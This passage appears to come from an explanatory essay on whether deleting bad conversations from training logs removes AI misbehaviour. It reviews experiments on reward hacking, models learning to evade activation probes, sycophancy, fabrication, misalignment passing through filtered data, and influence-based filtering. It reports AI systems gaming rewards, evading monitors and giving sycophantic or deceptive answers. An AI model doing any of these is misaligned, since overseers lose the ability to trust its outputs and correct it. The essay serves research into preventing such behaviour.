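In November 2026, Wong, Engels and Nanda compared the two approaches in a controlled experiment, reported in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems in an environment with a loophole that let a response earn the full reward without solving the problem. Exploiting such a loophole is called reward hacking. They ran each version of the training ten times, with the problems in a different order each time, and counted a run as reward hacking if exploits came to outnumber correct solutions. Without any countermeasure,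 all ten runs ended up reward hacking.

The researchers then used the environment's own labels to screen out every exploit. Reward hacking still emerged in four of the ten runs.

The screen removed a response only if it used the loophole and didn't also solve the problem. This left in responses where the model tried the exploit and failed, and others where it tried the exploit but also wrote a correct solution. The responses with correct solutions earned the full reward, so training made everything in them more likely, including the attempted exploit. No penalty counteracted this effect, because the successful exploits had been removed from the data.

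Deleting conversations that contain misbehaviour can leave others that encourage it. For example, an operator might delete every conversation in which the chatbot flattered a user and endorsed a false claim, but keep those in which it flattered a user who was right. Training on the remaining conversations would still teach the chatbot to flatter, and it could then flatter users who were wrong.

Real detectors also miss some misbehaviour. In Wong and colleagues' environment, a successful exploit earned 3.5 points and the penalty for being flagged was 3. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, an exploit earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. They estimate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25 after allowing for false alarms, so the penalty makes honesty the better choice. If the operator instead uses the same detector to decide what to delete, the 10% of exploits it misses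 still earn 3.5 points each, while honest attempts earn about 1.55. Training would then favour the remaining exploits, and the deleted ones would not offset this.

That calculation assumes a detector whose errors are random. Wong and colleagues also tested two realistic kinds, a probe that reads the model's internal activity and a language model that judges the finished response. With penalties based on either one, most runs still ended in reward hacking. Models penalised by the probe first exploited its existing errors, then their internal activity changed so that the probe no longer detected the exploits. In one run the penalties prevented all reward hacking, but the share of exploits that the probe could detect fell from 89% to 48%. Under the heaviest graded penalties, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that the probe didn't flag.

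When Wong and colleagues discarded the responses a probe flagged instead of penalising them, the models didn't learn to disguise their internal activity, though some still exploited the probe's existing mistakes. This screening brought no benefit when a language-model judge did the flagging, so the researchers recommend it only for probes, set sensitively enough to catch many near-misses too.

One experiment tested this on sycophancy, using a model that answered patients' medical questions, half of which suggested a wrong diagnosis. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing with a patient's mistake. Ordinary training made it more sycophantic, and penalties from a probe at its normal setting didn't help. Screening with a more sensitive probe, together with easier questions, lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 22.4 percentage points,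 to about the level of a model trained without the half-point reward. Medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points. But in a test at that setting, the probe caught 75% of sycophantic replies and also flagged 48% of the others, so an operator may have to discard about half of its good examples for this kind of deletion to work.

On a third task, writing biographies, the improved probe screening lowered the rate of heavily fabricated answers by only 9 points. The probe caught 68% of fabrications before training, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Penalties from a more capable language-model judge lowered the rate by 86.2 points.

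### Traits that pass through filtered data

Removing every bad reply may not be enough, because the harmless replies can carry traits of the model that wrote them. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from that research in which a teacher model with a fondness for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Students also became misaligned, giving harmful or deceptive answers, after training on numbers or code from a misaligned teacher.

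Later work by Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to a small number of tokens. Teachers with different traits would write the same thing at most points in a text but diverge at a few, and a student that imitates one teacher's choices at those points becomes more like that teacher. A filter for harmful content is unlikely to remove these tokens when the choice is between two harmless words.

Askin and colleagues tested whether misalignment spreads in this way through ordinary conversation. They made teacher models by fine-tuning well-behaved models on one kind of bad answer, such as bad medical advice or bad summaries of financial texts. Each student model started as a copy of the original model. In one method, the teacher replied to 240 harmless prompts, a language model removed any reply that looked misaligned, and the student imitated the rest.

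In the other method, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own replies, and training moves it towards the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the words in them. The student is given none of the teacher's text. Askin and colleagues ran this with and without a filter that removed misaligned replies before each update. The table gives the share of answers that were coherent but misaligned, averaged over the teachers and test questions.

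| Model | Teacher | Student imitating filtered replies | On-policy distillation, filtered | On-policy distillation, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 36.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 33.8% | 34.4% |

In distillation, the filter removed 15% to 20% of the replies and made almost no difference, probably because the misaligned teacher still scored every reply that remained. The imitation column is closer to what happens when an operator deletes conversations from its logs and trains a new version to imitate the rest. There, the students still gave misaligned answers at more than half their teachers' rate, although the filter had removed the bad replies. Askin and colleagues didn't report a student that imitated unfiltered replies, so the filter may have reduced the transfer without stopping it.

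How much misalignment the model picked up from filtered data depended on the subject of the conversations. On a narrower set of test questions, the original Llama model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. This rose to 57.6% after it imitated misaligned teachers' filtered replies to ordinary prompts, but only to 25.6% after it imitated the same teachers' filtered solutions to mathematics problems, even though there were over six times as many mathematics examples.

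Researchers had trained these teachers to give bad answers, so they were far worse than a typical chatbot. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations would presumably pass on much less misbehaviour. The experiments resemble deployment in one respect, because successive versions of a commercial model often start from the same weights, as the students and teachers did here.

Distillation can also reduce misalignment. Askin and colleagues retrained misaligned students on the same unsafe conversations that had made them misaligned, but with a well-behaved teacher supplying the probabilities. The Llama student's rate of misaligned answers fell from 75.3% to 3.3%, and the Qwen student's fell from 70.1% to 0.4%. If an operator's latest model has picked up a bad trait, training it to match an older, well-behaved version may therefore work better than cleaning up the logs.

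### What models learn from stories about AI

Other experiments support deletion. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves worse if it is trained on text about AI systems behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text, and varied only the material about AI. For one model, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as evil, about 9% of the total. For two others, they kept everything and added invented articles, stories and papers, about 1% of the data, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

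The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, which fell into two groups. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first group but not the second.

| Training data | Bad choices, first group | Bad choices, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
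| Accounts of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the material clearly helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the added documents, an AI considers the harmful option and decides against it. A model trained on filtered data has seen few AIs make such a decision either way. Similarly, Meta's researchers found that their small chatbot became much safer when they replaced its offensive replies with polite refusals, but not when they filtered the offensive replies out.

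The advantage of training on good examples persisted after further training as a chat assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on extra accounts of bad behaviour also did better than the unfiltered one after the chat training. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it. This counts against deletion, but they trained each model only once, and multiple-choice scenarios are a crude test of conduct.

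These documents were about AI in general, not transcripts of the model's own conversations. The results are most relevant to cases like Grok's posts of July 2025, where news reports and jokes about the posts remained after the posts were gone. Filtering out that coverage might help, but these results suggest that adding accounts of AI systems handling similar provocation well would help more.

Tice and colleagues still see a use for removing some material. Detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, for example, could help a model work out when someone is watching it.

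### Removing the most influential examples

Deleting conversations based on how embarrassing they are relies on the assumption that the worst-looking ones do the most damage. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of a set of questions, most of them unrelated to career advice. This spread of misalignment beyond the training topic is known as emergent misalignment.

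They estimated how much each example had contributed. The simpler of their two methods compares two directions in which the weights could move:

influence = (g · h) ÷ (|g| × |h|)

Here g is the change to the weights from training on the example, and h is the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. The score is near 1 if the two changes point the same way and near −1 if they point in opposite directions. Paulo and colleagues then removed a fifth of the examples, chosen by different methods, and retrained the original model 12 times for each method. The table shows the results when the examples were chosen by their more elaborate method, at random, and by WildGuard, a classifier that flags harmful text.

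| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Chosen at random | about 45% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |

Removing some examples helped while removing others made the model worse, and how harmful an example looked was a poor guide to its effect. The influential examples tended to be more confident and more clearly wrong, but neither quality explained much of the difference in influence. The influence scores also depended on the model. Removing examples from OLMo's training data was generally less effective when they had been chosen for their influence on other models, so an operator would probably have to recalculate the scores for each new base model.

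Every example in that dataset was bad advice. When Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed the model's behaviour about as much as filtering by influence did. The mixed dataset is more like an operator's logs, where most conversations are harmless, so this result suggests that an ordinary harmfulness filter can achieve much of the effect of influence filtering.

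The filter may have to be very thorough, though. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 295 examples, produced as much misalignment as training on all of it. A filter that caught 95% of the harmful conversations could therefore leave enough to misalign a model, although good conversations in the same logs would dilute the ones it missed.

*Concept Influence* (2026) reports that removing small, influential subsets of training data reliably reduced misalignment, including in a real dataset used to train assistants that nobody had deliberately corrupted. The paper suggests that deleting groups of related examples may be more dependable than judging each example separately.

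Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to find harmful examples before training. A language model read a dataset and rated how strongly training on it would push a model towards faults such as deception or sycophancy, and a classifier used those ratings to choose which conversations to drop. They tested this on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public set of chat training data, all of which had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. On multiple-choice tests, four models trained on the remaining conversations picked up less misalignment than copies trained on all 1,000. The results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of conversations at random.

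The benefit of filtering was least certain in open-ended conversations. On an automated audit of GPT-4.1, the score for concerning behaviour rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on all of it, a difference within the margin of error. Of these experiments, this one is probably the closest to the situation of an operator whose filter removes subtle problems from ordinary conversations.

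### When deletion works

Deletion is most likely to work when the misbehaviour is confined to recognisable examples and the operator trains by imitation. If the operator also penalises failures, it should penalise the misbehaviour too, or at least ensure that a discarded example never scores better than a failed one. However, if the detector reads the model's internal activity, penalties can teach the model to evade it, so it may be safer to use the detector as a sensitive filter that only discards examples.

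The effect of deletion also depends on which model the operator retrains. If the operator continues from weights that already have the trait, deletion only stops the logs from reinforcing it. If training restarts from a clean earlier version, deletion can keep the trait from returning, but the remaining replies from the misbehaving version may still carry some of it. The operator could leave out all of that version's replies, including those that look harmless, or have a well-behaved model rewrite them.

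If outdated instructions were the whole cause of Grok's posts, as xAI's account suggests, the posts were good candidates for deletion, because they were easy to recognise and the model's weights may not have needed repair. Composer's broken calls were poor candidates, because training had led the agent to make them, and discarding more of them would have strengthened its incentive to do so.

An operator with an archive of deleted conversations can test the retrained model on the prompts that led to the original misbehaviour, and on similar new ones, to see whether deletion removed the behaviour.
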